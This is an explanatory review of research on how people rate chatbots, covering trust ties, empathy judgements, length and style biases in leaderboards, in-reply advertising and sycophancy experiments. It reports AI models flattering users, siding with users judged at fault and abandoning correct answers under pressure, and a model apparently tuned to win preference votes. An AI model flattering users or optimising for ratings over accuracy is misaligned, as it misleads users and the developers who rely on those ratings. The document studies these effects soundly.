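All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells access to them. The finding that a ranking can mislead unless it draws on a demographically balanced sample suits the company's business. That doesn't make it wrong, and the team has released the data for others to check. But only one person rated each conversation, so the data can't show whether a second participant would have judged the same conversations to be ties.

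### Why so many people called a tie on trust

The two models in a pair may well have behaved equally responsibly in a short chat, because large developers train their chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and to sound careful. The way the software chose pairs can't explain why there were so many more ties on trust than on the overall winner, since every question used the same pairs. But it would have made ties more common, because the software favoured matches with an uncertain outcome.

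Another possibility is that the conversations seldom tested trust. An AI model that sorted the transcripts classed 71.5 per cent of conversations as requests for information and 10.5 per cent as requests for personal advice. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9 per cent, followed by sport, technology and cooking. A participant who asks two models for a pasta recipe has little reason to think either is less ethical. Petrova and colleagues favour this explanation, and it seems the most likely main cause. They have released the data, so someone could check whether ties on trust were rarer in conversations about health than about cooking.

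Participants may also have missed real differences. If two models confidently give different doses of a medicine, at least one may be wrong, but someone who had to ask about the dose can't easily tell which. The question also combined reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so a person who found one model more open about its limits and the other more cautious might reasonably have chosen a tie. Her answer would look the same in the data as if she had noticed no difference.

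News coverage can hide this uncertainty. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* reports that Google's model rose from 16 to 69 per cent on HUMAINE's trust measure. The article explains that these percentages show how often the model ranked first on trust, ethics and safety across demographic groups. They are not the share of users who trusted it. A model could narrowly come first in most groups even if most participants called a tie.

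### Judging empathy in text

Studies of empathy help show which social qualities people can judge from text, because researchers have broken empathy into narrower questions. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and the other offered support. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three AI models answered 21 questions drawn from four questionnaires.

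The table shows seven of the questions. The figures are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses. The expert column shows the median for the three pairs of experts, and the other columns compare the experts' median answer with the crowd's and with Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

| Question about the supporter | Experts with each other | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
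| Gave practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Explored the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Asked the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Expressed warmth, compassion or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Paraphrased to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Dismissed the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

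Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less about whether a supporter had shown understanding. Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 among experts, 0.60 between experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its results table supports 0.33.

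Crowd workers agreed with the experts most on warmth, the only question on which that agreement exceeded the experts' median agreement with each other. This suggests ordinary readers can recognise expressions of warmth in writing, at least when the options are none, weak or strong. But the workers had received an hour's training, and recognising a warm phrase is easier than judging whether it would comfort anyone.

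Crowdworkers scored supporters higher than the experts did on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48 per cent of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. When one supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts thought this brushed the problem aside. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the other three called it validating, encouraging or understanding.

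The experts also had trouble telling similar qualities apart. One questionnaire asked separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of its nine questions, an expert's answers to the other questions predicted more than 90 per cent of the variation in the score. Good agreement on "validated" and "accepted" may therefore reflect agreement on a single quality.

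The experts weren't clearly right about how the support felt, either. On six questions that the people seeking support had also rated, the crowd's scores matched theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the support seekers may both just have rated generously, which would raise their agreement. That could be so, but the experts were applying a professional standard for supportive writing, and someone can feel supported by a reply that doesn't meet it.

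Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) reports that AI models judged empathy almost as well as experts. This result measures the models' agreement with the experts, so it has the same limit. Agreement also varied by question. Gemini did little better than chance at matching the experts on dismissed emotions, a failure that a developer would particularly want to catch.

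More recent findings are more favourable to ordinary readers. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that participants reliably judged replies that met established criteria to be more expressive of empathy. People may recognise the more empathetic reply even if they score individual replies too generously. *Reading between the lines* (2026) found that AI models matched or exceeded people at reading emotions from text. It concludes that words alone can support accurate judgements of emotion, though people may not make full use of them. If so, the text contains some differences that raters miss, and better instructions might help raters find them.

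### One reply, two reasonable readings

Better instructions wouldn't settle every disagreement. In *GrowLoop*, an Alibaba project, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) had three experts rate 712 chatbot replies as fatally flawed, poor or good, based on how humanlike they were. All three gave the same rating to 51.1 per cent of the replies.

In one conversation, a woman who had argued with her long-distance boyfriend told the chatbot to forget it and said she was going to sleep. It replied in one short sentence that she should rest and not think too much, and that things would work themselves out. One annotator found this too brief to be comforting. Another thought it suitably restrained, because she wanted to be alone and the chatbot had let her go.

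Both annotators noticed that the reply was short, and both had a sensible reason for their rating. Lin and colleagues treat disagreements like this as differences in people's standards rather than mistakes. Researchers could avoid this disagreement by asking a narrower question, such as whether the reply respected her wish to stop talking, but then they wouldn't learn that some users would have felt abandoned.

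### Scenarios built to bring out one quality

Petrova and colleagues recommend that researchers comparing chatbots on a quality such as trust use specially designed scenarios instead of open-ended chats. They suggest scenarios involving sensitive subjects, ethical boundaries and high-stakes requests for advice. For the quarrel, a trust scenario could have the user give only her side and then demand to know whether her friend is a bad person. An adaptability scenario could have her say, after two rounds of advice, that she only wants to talk. Every chatbot would then have to respond to the situation that tests the quality, rather than only a few encountering it by chance.

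Lin and colleagues have built such scenarios on a larger scale. They list ten ways for a chatbot to fail, including giving a long answer to a simple question, claiming to have bodily sensations, and reacting mechanically to good or bad news. AI models write conversations that each lead up to one of these failures over several turns. The 712 replies that divided the experts came from these conversations, so a targeted scenario doesn't guarantee agreement. But the experts rated humanlikeness in general, and we don't know whether they would have agreed more about the specific failure each scenario was meant to provoke.

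Researchers also need to check that raters can detect the quality. They could write two replies to the same message, one that uses the detail about the two apologies and one that ignores it, and ask raters which is more attentive. If most raters can't choose correctly, a tie between real chatbots on that question is little evidence that they are equally attentive. If researchers made the inattentive reply warmer, they could also test for a halo effect, because raters swayed by their general impression would call that reply more attentive. Raters would have something specific to look for, as they do when marking behaviours turn by turn.

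Scenarios have the drawback of being somewhat less realistic than real conversations. A volunteer acting out a quarrel can't say whether a reply would have comforted her if the quarrel had been real. Developers might also train their chatbots to do well on familiar scenarios, so researchers would need to keep writing new ones. And if a chatbot responds well when a user demands that it condemn a friend, that doesn't show it can be trusted about medicines, so researchers would need a separate scenario to test that.

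## Errors raters overlook and features of style that raise ratings

Even when a well-designed scenario makes a chatbot fail, the rater may not notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how often raters overlook errors and what makes errors easier to overlook. The chatbots they used are long out of date, so the error rates don't describe current ones, but their method of testing raters is still useful.

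### What raters missed in 2023

For their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 texts, most written by four chatbots and the rest by people. The tasks were to summarise a news article, describe a product or answer a how-to question. One group of Prolific workers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

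Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request, such as a summary that changes what the article reported, lowered them much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were the rarest, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the chatbots hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. A user asked one chatbot how to make sloe gin. When instructed to be cautious, it replied that it didn't know much about the subject and explained ordinary gin instead. When instructed to be authoritative, it went straight into a recipe. Workers marked errors in 1,500 such replies, and the researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

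| Hidden instruction | Replies in which workers reported a factual error | Replies in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Workers reported three times as many errors in the cautious replies as in the authoritative ones, whereas the researchers found half as many in the cautious replies. The researchers' percentages fit counts of about 6 errors in 48 cautious replies and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, a sample so small that the cautious replies may not have been more accurate. But chance can't plausibly explain why workers reported errors in only 2.2 per cent of authoritative replies when the researchers found them in 24.6 per cent. The researchers had a hypothesis to test, and they admit that their own marks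 weren't strictly unbiased.

Complex language had much less effect. Workers reported factual errors about equally often in simple and complex replies, although Hosking and colleagues had expected complex language to make a reply seem more knowledgeable.

Assertive replies also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that an assertive tone raises scores, because raters may call a reply assertive when they think it is good.

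*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) supports the finding that raters penalize factual errors too little. Crowdworkers, experts and AI models compared deliberately flawed answers, and those with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The paper first circulated in 2023, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots. More recent evidence comes mainly from large collections of votes, which show how length, layout and tone affect people's choices but not which errors they missed.

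### Why style is easier to judge than facts

A rater can see that a reply is long and has neat headings before reading it, and can usually tell from one sentence whether it is fluent and confident. But to check its facts, the rater has to pick out each claim, find a source and compare the two.

Hosking and colleagues told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay gave them little reason to spend long on it. Workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of replies for seven to ten kinds of error. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on each pair. Someone who took ten minutes per pair to look things up would have earned £3.60 an hour.

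The workers agreed with each other most about refusals, which are easy to spot, and least about factual errors. Their agreement was 0.94 and 0.64 respectively, on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa.

Raters who haven't checked a fact may judge it by their general impression of the reply, as in the halo effect. Hosking and colleagues tested this by sometimes showing workers a reply that the same chatbot had written for a different request. The workers rightly marked these replies as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

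People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so Arena's voters may struggle to judge whether a reply is correct. A voter who asks whether two medicines are safe together can see which reply is better organised, but may have no idea which one is right.

### How length and layout affect votes

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, runs a ranking of chatbots. Its chat app occasionally shows users two replies to the same message, without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a reply that was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the other won 20 per cent of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent.

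Those figures don't isolate the effect of length, since better models may also write longer replies. After Scale AI accounted for differences between models, longer replies, richer formatting and slower loading were still associated with more votes. Scale AI suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the link with slower loading.

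Longer isn't always better. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer replies only up to the point where the replies began to repeat themselves.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

Arena introduced a style-controlled ranking in August 2024, when it was still called Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published by the research group behind the site, explains the method. Arena normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a strength for each chatbot from its wins and losses. Style control adds terms for differences in style between the two replies:

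P(A beats B) = σ(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γ*₁*z*₁ + *γ*₂*z*₂ + *γ*₃*z*₃ + *γ*₄*z*₄)

Here *β*_A and *β*_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns the sum into a probability. Each *z* is the difference between the replies in one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists), and each *γ* is the weight that voters appear to give that feature. The software estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes, then ranks the chatbots by strength alone.

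The software measures differences in style proportionally. For length, it divides the difference between the two replies' token counts by their total. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens give 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens give 20 / 60, or 0.33. The software then rescales these figures so that the weights for different features are comparable.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer would win 56 per cent of votes between equally strong chatbots. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore seems to come from the greater length of replies that contain them.

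The adjustment changed the order considerably. The table shows some of the changes at Arena and in Scale AI's ranking from a year later, which also adjusts for loading time.

| Ranking | Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, August 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
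| Scale AI, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Scale AI, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| Scale AI, September 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, but the table shows how much a ranking can depend on whether it is adjusted for style. Some models kept their positions, including the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, which came first at Arena with or without the adjustment.

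In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Arena's method to emoji and emotional tone. Responses with a positive tone attracted more votes, and adjusting for this lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That month, LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental model to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

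Arena has since used the same technique to correct for biases unrelated to style. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 Arena began correcting for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

### When length is a merit

One objection to style control is that a longer reply may be better. A recipe with numbered steps is easier to follow than one in a single paragraph, and a mathematical answer that shows its working is more useful than a bare result. Lambert argues that style is closely tied to the information a text conveys, and that people also value style for its own sake. On this view, making a chatbot more fun to talk to improves it.

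Votes alone don't show whether longer replies deserve their higher ratings, because padding and useful explanations could produce the same votes. Suppose chatbot A's replies are always one standard deviation longer than chatbot B's, and A wins 56 per cent of the votes. With Arena's weight for length, the style-controlled ranking would rate the two chatbots equal. That is right if A's extra sentences are padding, but if they contain explanations that readers need, the adjustment has removed a real advantage.

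LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning, for example, might improve an answer while making it longer. It said it hoped to run randomised trials. Such a trial could show some people a reply in plain paragraphs and others the same words as a list, so that any difference in votes would come from the layout. Length is harder to test because adding words usually adds content. Researchers could add sentences that only repeat earlier ones, but that would measure the effect of padding, not of useful detail.

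A style-controlled ranking may also correct too little. Arena's original version adjusted for length and three kinds of formatting but not for confident wording, so a chatbot that gained votes by sounding confident would have kept that advantage in the ranking. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, confident wording made errors harder to spot.

The objection is even stronger for interactional qualities. A chatbot conveys warmth largely through its wording, so a ranking that adjusts for positive tone may remove some of the quality that a researcher wants to measure. In the quarrel example, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful" is a feature of style, but it also provides most of the reply's warmth. Researchers comparing chatbots on warmth should therefore report the unadjusted ranking too. If a chatbot's lead disappears when they adjust for tone, they can attribute the lead to tone but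 still can't tell whether the chatbot deserved it.

### Advertising inside a reply

Most users would presumably want to know if part of a chatbot's reply was an advertisement. Ai, Liu and colleagues (*LLMAdBench*, 2026) studied where in a reply people prefer advertisements to appear. They matched an advertisement to each of 258 real conversations with a chatbot. For example, one user asked about the Booking app, and the advertisement recommended Expedia for flights and hotels. The researchers inserted each advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, and left the answer itself unchanged.

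Annotators compared every pair of advertisement positions, once with the advertisement marked "Sponsored" and once without the label. They answered questions including which version was better overall, which made the advertisement easier to notice, and which seemed more trustworthy and less manipulative. They never compared a labelled version with an unlabelled one, so the study doesn't show whether people prefer labelled advertisements.

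The table gives a score for each position. The four scores in a column add up to 1, so a score of 0.25 would mean that people neither favoured nor disliked that position.

| Position of the advertisement | Preferred overall, no label | Preferred overall, label | Easier to notice, no label | Easier to notice, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 | 0.802 | 0.605 |
| Early in the answer | 0.234 | 0.209 | 0.046 | 0.200 |
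| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 | 0.017 | 0.105 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 | 0.136 | 0.091 |

When the advertisement had no label, people preferred it late in the answer, where they also found it hardest to notice. They judged that position the most trustworthy and least manipulative. When the advertisement was labeled, they preferred it after the answer on both questions. The label made advertisements inside the answer easier to notice relative to the other positions.

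Some of these differences may come from the wording of the advertisements, which varied slightly because an AI model rewrote each one to fit the sentences around it.

The overall preferences were highly repeatable. Ai and colleagues randomly split the conversations in half 100 times, calculated the four scores for each half, and measured how closely the two sets matched. After correcting for the smaller size of each half, they found an average match of 0.966 without the label and 0.975 with it, where 1 is a perfect match.

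These figures show that a different set of conversations would probably produce much the same average scores, but not that individual raters agreed. The number of judgments works out at exactly one per question for each comparison, so nobody can check whether a second person would have given the same answer. The scores also imply that people's choices varied a good deal. Leaving out ties, people would choose the most popular unlabelled position over the least popular one about 73 per cent of the time, and over the runner-up only 56 per cent.

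The figures also don't show that an ordinary reader would have noticed the advertisement. The annotators knew that every reply contained one. They had to copy it out and say which version placed it earlier, and the researchers replaced any answers that failed these checks. Readers who didn't know that the line about Expedia was paid for, and took it for the chatbot's own advice, might still prefer the version that reads more smoothly, and their scores could be just as repeatable.

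Ai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tang and colleagues in which many of the 179 participants failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's replies, and sometimes preferred replies with undisclosed advertising. A developer who relied only on overall preference would have a reason to leave advertisements unlabelled and put them where people are least likely to notice them.

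Asking people directly about manipulation added little here. Without the label, people who chose a winner on both questions picked the same version as less manipulative and better overall 97 per cent of the time. They may have judged manipulation by how smoothly the reply read.

### What helps raters catch errors

Access to sources doesn't help raters much if they have no time to use them. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment could look up anything, but they reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers found. A team that wants facts checked should probably pay by the hour or ask for a source for each claim. The experiment didn't compare amounts of time or kinds of pay, so it can't show how much changing either would help.

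Asking raters to score accuracy separately may not be enough either. When Wu and Aji had answers scored on several qualities instead of one overall, the judgments made by AI models improved significantly, particularly on factual accuracy, but those made by crowdworkers did not. Raters who score accuracy separately have to think about facts, but checking those facts still takes just as long.

Looking for errors first seems to change what raters pay attention to. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, the workers who had looked for errors also gave each reply an overall score, and their scores tracked the errors they had marked more closely than did the scores of people who had only rated overall quality. Looking for errors first may therefore make a preference rating depend more on them, although the workers may just have wanted their answers to be consistent.

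Expertise plausibly helps raters find errors, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of time and motivation. The researchers who found so many more errors than the workers knew more about chatbots, but they also had a strong reason to check carefully, and they weren't necessarily experts on gin or household products. On specialised questions, an expert can recognise a mistake without looking it up, which saves much of the work of checking. But the clinicians who tested VERA-MH often disagreed, so a team should test its experts on replies with known errors before relying on them.

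AI models can check text cheaply, but they have biases. Feuer and colleagues (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that AI judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy and safety. In LLMAdBench, even the most consistent of eight AI judges gave an inconsistent answer in about a quarter of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two replies. Hosking and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues, which found that people can rely too much on an AI model's explanation when it is convincing but wrong. An assistant that showed raters a relevant source passage without giving a verdict might reduce that risk, but researchers would still need to test whether raters read the passage.

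Adding more raters can help, but not if researchers just take a majority vote. Hosking and colleagues generally combined about four people's marks for each reply by taking the most common answer, and averaged ties. Suppose each of four people independently has a 30 per cent chance of spotting an error. Counting a tie as half, their combined answer would register it only about 22 per cent of the time, because those who missed it would usually outvote those who saw it. The workers' low error rates may therefore partly reflect how the researchers combined the answers, though this can't explain why tone made such a difference.

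If the team instead investigated every error that anyone reported, it would catch this one 76 per cent of the time. But it would also have to investigate false alarms, and would still miss errors that nobody noticed because the reply sounded confident.

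## Why agreeable chatbots are rated well

When a chatbot agrees with a rater's opinion, she may feel she has already checked the reply, because she worked out the opinion herself. With a medical claim she can't check, she may at least realise that she hasn't checked it. Suppose she describes a quarrel with a friend and adds that the friend is being childish. One chatbot replies that she has every right to be hurt and that the friend is behaving immaturely. Another says that the friend may just need time. The first reply looks to her like good judgement because it matches her own conclusion.

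Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when that isn't warranted. The first reply is sycophantic if the friend isn't being childish, and the woman is in a poor position to judge whether the friend is.

People can reward agreement without being vain, because agreement from a chatbot can be evidence of its good judgment. Suppose a rater thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she is right about her friend. She also thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be a good judge, right 90 per cent of the time, or a poor one, right half the time. A good judge would agree with her 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a poor one 50 per cent of the time. If the chatbot agrees, the chance that it is a good judge rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 34 per cent, so she is right, given her beliefs, to rate it lower.

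Her calculation leaves out chatbots that agree with everyone. If she thought this one was equally likely to be a good judge or to always agree, its agreement would lower the chance that it is a good judge from 50 to 43 per cent. But she can't tell from a single conversation whether it would have agreed with her friend too.

### Ratings of a chatbot that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms a person's actions or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you", it is disagreeing with them, but in a way they probably welcome.

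Even trained readers struggle to identify milder forms of affirmation. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had two students label replies as explicitly affirming the user's action, implicitly affirming it, not affirming it, or neutral. The students agreed on 49 per cent of replies, with a kappa of 0.31. When the researchers counted only the explicit cases, agreement rose to 84 per cent and kappa to 0.67. The students mostly had trouble telling implicit affirmation from neutrality.

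The researchers tested 11 models between March and August 2025 on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. Newer models have replaced most of the 11, but the effect of such replies on ratings depends less on the model than this percentage does.

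Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments to measure that effect. In two, people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts, then read a reply that either sided with them or said they were wrong. One of these also varied the reply's tone, and the other varied whether the reply was said to come from a person or an AI model. In the third, people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored each item after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one, on scales up to 7.

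| Item | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
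| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's behaviour. People also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. In an exploratory analysis, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one.

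The imagined conflicts suggest that people rate advice differently when they put themselves in the writer's place. Reddit's readers had blamed the writers as onlookers, while participants who imagined being the writers gave higher ratings to the reply that excused them. The two groups were different people, so some participants may have disagreed with Reddit, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other people's judgements as the standard.

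When participants were told that a person had written the reply, they rated its quality 0.64 points higher and their trust in the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher, although the text was identical. This did not significantly change how much the reply swayed them, so distrusting advice from an AI model did not make participants less susceptible to it.

### Comparing praise with blame

The live-chat ratings compare flattery with automatic disapproval, not with honest advice. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done. They had asked participants for ambiguous disputes, in which some participants had presumably behaved well. A participant who had behaved well but was told otherwise had good reason to give the chatbot a low score.

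This objection applies less to the imagined conflicts, because outsiders had judged the writer to be wrong. Critical replies to those conflicts were more likely to be good advice, yet the gap in quality ratings was wider than in the live chat.

None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, so we can't tell how much of each difference comes from the sycophantic reply raising a score and how much from the critical reply lowering it. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

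Participants also wrote down their impressions of the AI model. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to find comments that called the model objective or unbiased. Such comments appeared in 7 per cent of reflections on the sycophantic version and 8 per cent of those on the critical one, a difference that chance could explain. Comments on the sycophantic version included the phrase "helpful guidance free from bias".

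This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it may appear. Few people mentioned objectivity, and the count leaves out anyone who thought about it without writing it down. The later journal article says participants "frequently" described sycophantic models in such terms, which overstates a rate of 7 per cent. In the live chat, neither version was objective, since one sided with every user and the other against every user. The result suggests that a few people mistook each kind of bias for fairness, rather than that people can't tell flattery from fairness.

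Believing the adviser is objective does seem to matter. In the experiment that varied the source, the sycophantic reply had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. They became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends.

### Accuracy and approval in four personas

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered a real reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic persona had to affirm the user before gently raising any concern. The strongly sycophantic persona had to agree, and to back down whenever the user objected. The default version had no such instructions, so it shows how people rate ordinary behaviour.

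They first tested the personas on published sets of questions. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong, and in this test a simulated user kept arguing for an incorrect answer. They used MMLU-Pro to test general knowledge without any pressure from a user. In a third test, they presented each of 1,591 conflicts twice, once from each side, and counted how often the chatbot told both people that they weren't at fault.

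| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Accuracy without pressure | Excused both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% | 19.4% |
| Default | 59.6% | 54.3% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% | 62.7% |

The first two columns come from different questions, so only comparisons between personas are meaningful. The strongly sycophantic persona answered general knowledge questions as well as the others. Its 8.7 per cent is mostly the result of following the instruction to back down.

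In the first of two studies with people, 200 Americans each discussed three statements with one persona: that social media companies should moderate content more strongly, that a four-day week should become standard, and that governments should ban single-use plastics. After each discussion, they said how far they agreed that the chatbot had treated their viewpoint respectfully, that they trusted its information and reasoning, and that they were satisfied with the conversation.

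On five-point scales, the objective persona scored 0.71 to 0.81 lower than the other three on respect and 0.47 to 0.64 lower on satisfaction. Its trust score was 0.52 lower than the default's. These figures are adjusted for differences in topic and in people's initial opinions, confidence and familiarity with the subject.

Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the default on any of the three ratings. Their satisfaction scores were 0.12 and 0.17 below the default's, and their respect scores were within 0.07 of the default's. With about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small advantage, but it found no sign of a large one.

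The default chatbot may have left little room for improvement, since its average satisfaction score was already 4.41 out of 5. It was also fairly sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view in 72 to 80 per cent of cases on tests where a neutral chatbot would score 50. When users said they liked a piece of work, it made its feedback more positive slightly more often than either sycophantic persona did. Some people may also find heavy flattery irritating, which could have cancelled out any gain from the extra agreement.

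The ratings differed between personas much more than people's opinions did. Participants changed their answer about the statement in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions, whichever persona they talked to. Their confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6 per cent of those with the default. We don't know whether the people who became less confident had been too confident before.

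In the second study, 198 people wrote two complaint e-mails, one to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each draft after feedback from one persona. People who used the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. An AI model graded the drafts from 0 to 5. Average scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34, depending on the persona, and Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between personas in the quality of the final e-mails. They analysed revisions and writing quality in this study, so the lower ratings for respect, trust and satisfaction come only from the discussions.

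### What the lower ratings mean

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy with test questions that participants never saw. Participants instead discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree, so someone discussing the four-day week, for example, could not see the sycophantic persona abandon a correct answer. The study therefore does not show that people prefer inaccurate answers. Naveed and Fain make the same point and suggest measuring accuracy and approval in the same conversation.

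The personas also differed in manner. The objective one had instructions to skip unnecessary praise, be brief, and point out flawed assumptions even when nobody had asked, while the sycophantic ones had instructions to be warm and supportive. Users may have disliked the disagreement, the brisk tone or the shorter replies. Length is plausibly part of the explanation, given the earlier evidence on votes.

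In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately. Replies that took the user's side scored significantly higher for quality, but warm, informal replies did not score significantly higher than plain ones. That makes tone alone less likely to explain Naveed and Fain's result. But Cheng and colleagues compared friendly wording with neutral wording, and bluntness may put people off more than friendliness attracts them. A better test would give some users the same criticism warmly and others curtly, and vary the tone of agreement in the same way.

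A low score for respect may also be accurate. People rated the statement "The LLM treated my viewpoint respectfully", and someone who offers an opinion on plastics and gets a list of its flaws may fairly feel that the chatbot didn't. The objective persona still averaged 3.66, above the midpoint, so people leaned towards calling it respectful. The score is a valid record of how the discussion felt, but not a valid measure of good advice.

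The trust rating is harder to defend in this way, because the question was about the chatbot's information and reasoning. People trusted the default more than the objective persona, though the default abandoned correct answers far more readily under pressure. Participants couldn't have known that from discussions averaging 3.4 exchanges, but their ratings would still have misled a developer who wanted to know which version was more reliable.

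### Ratings at once and outcomes three weeks later

Users might reasonably accept some flattery if it benefited them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) looked for such benefits in five studies with 3,075 people. They compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Both versions had the same instructions on tone, which separates agreement from tone better than Naveed and Fain's personas did. But the researchers also used a second step to remove validating phrases from the neutral version's replies, which may have made it sound colder.

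In one study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions. They rated the sycophantic version higher for understanding and care, for recognising their strengths, and for making them feel sure what to do. They did not rate it significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives.

People may still choose the agreeable chatbot. Another 500 people had three short exchanges each with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Asking only which chatbot was "better" would not have shown this difference.

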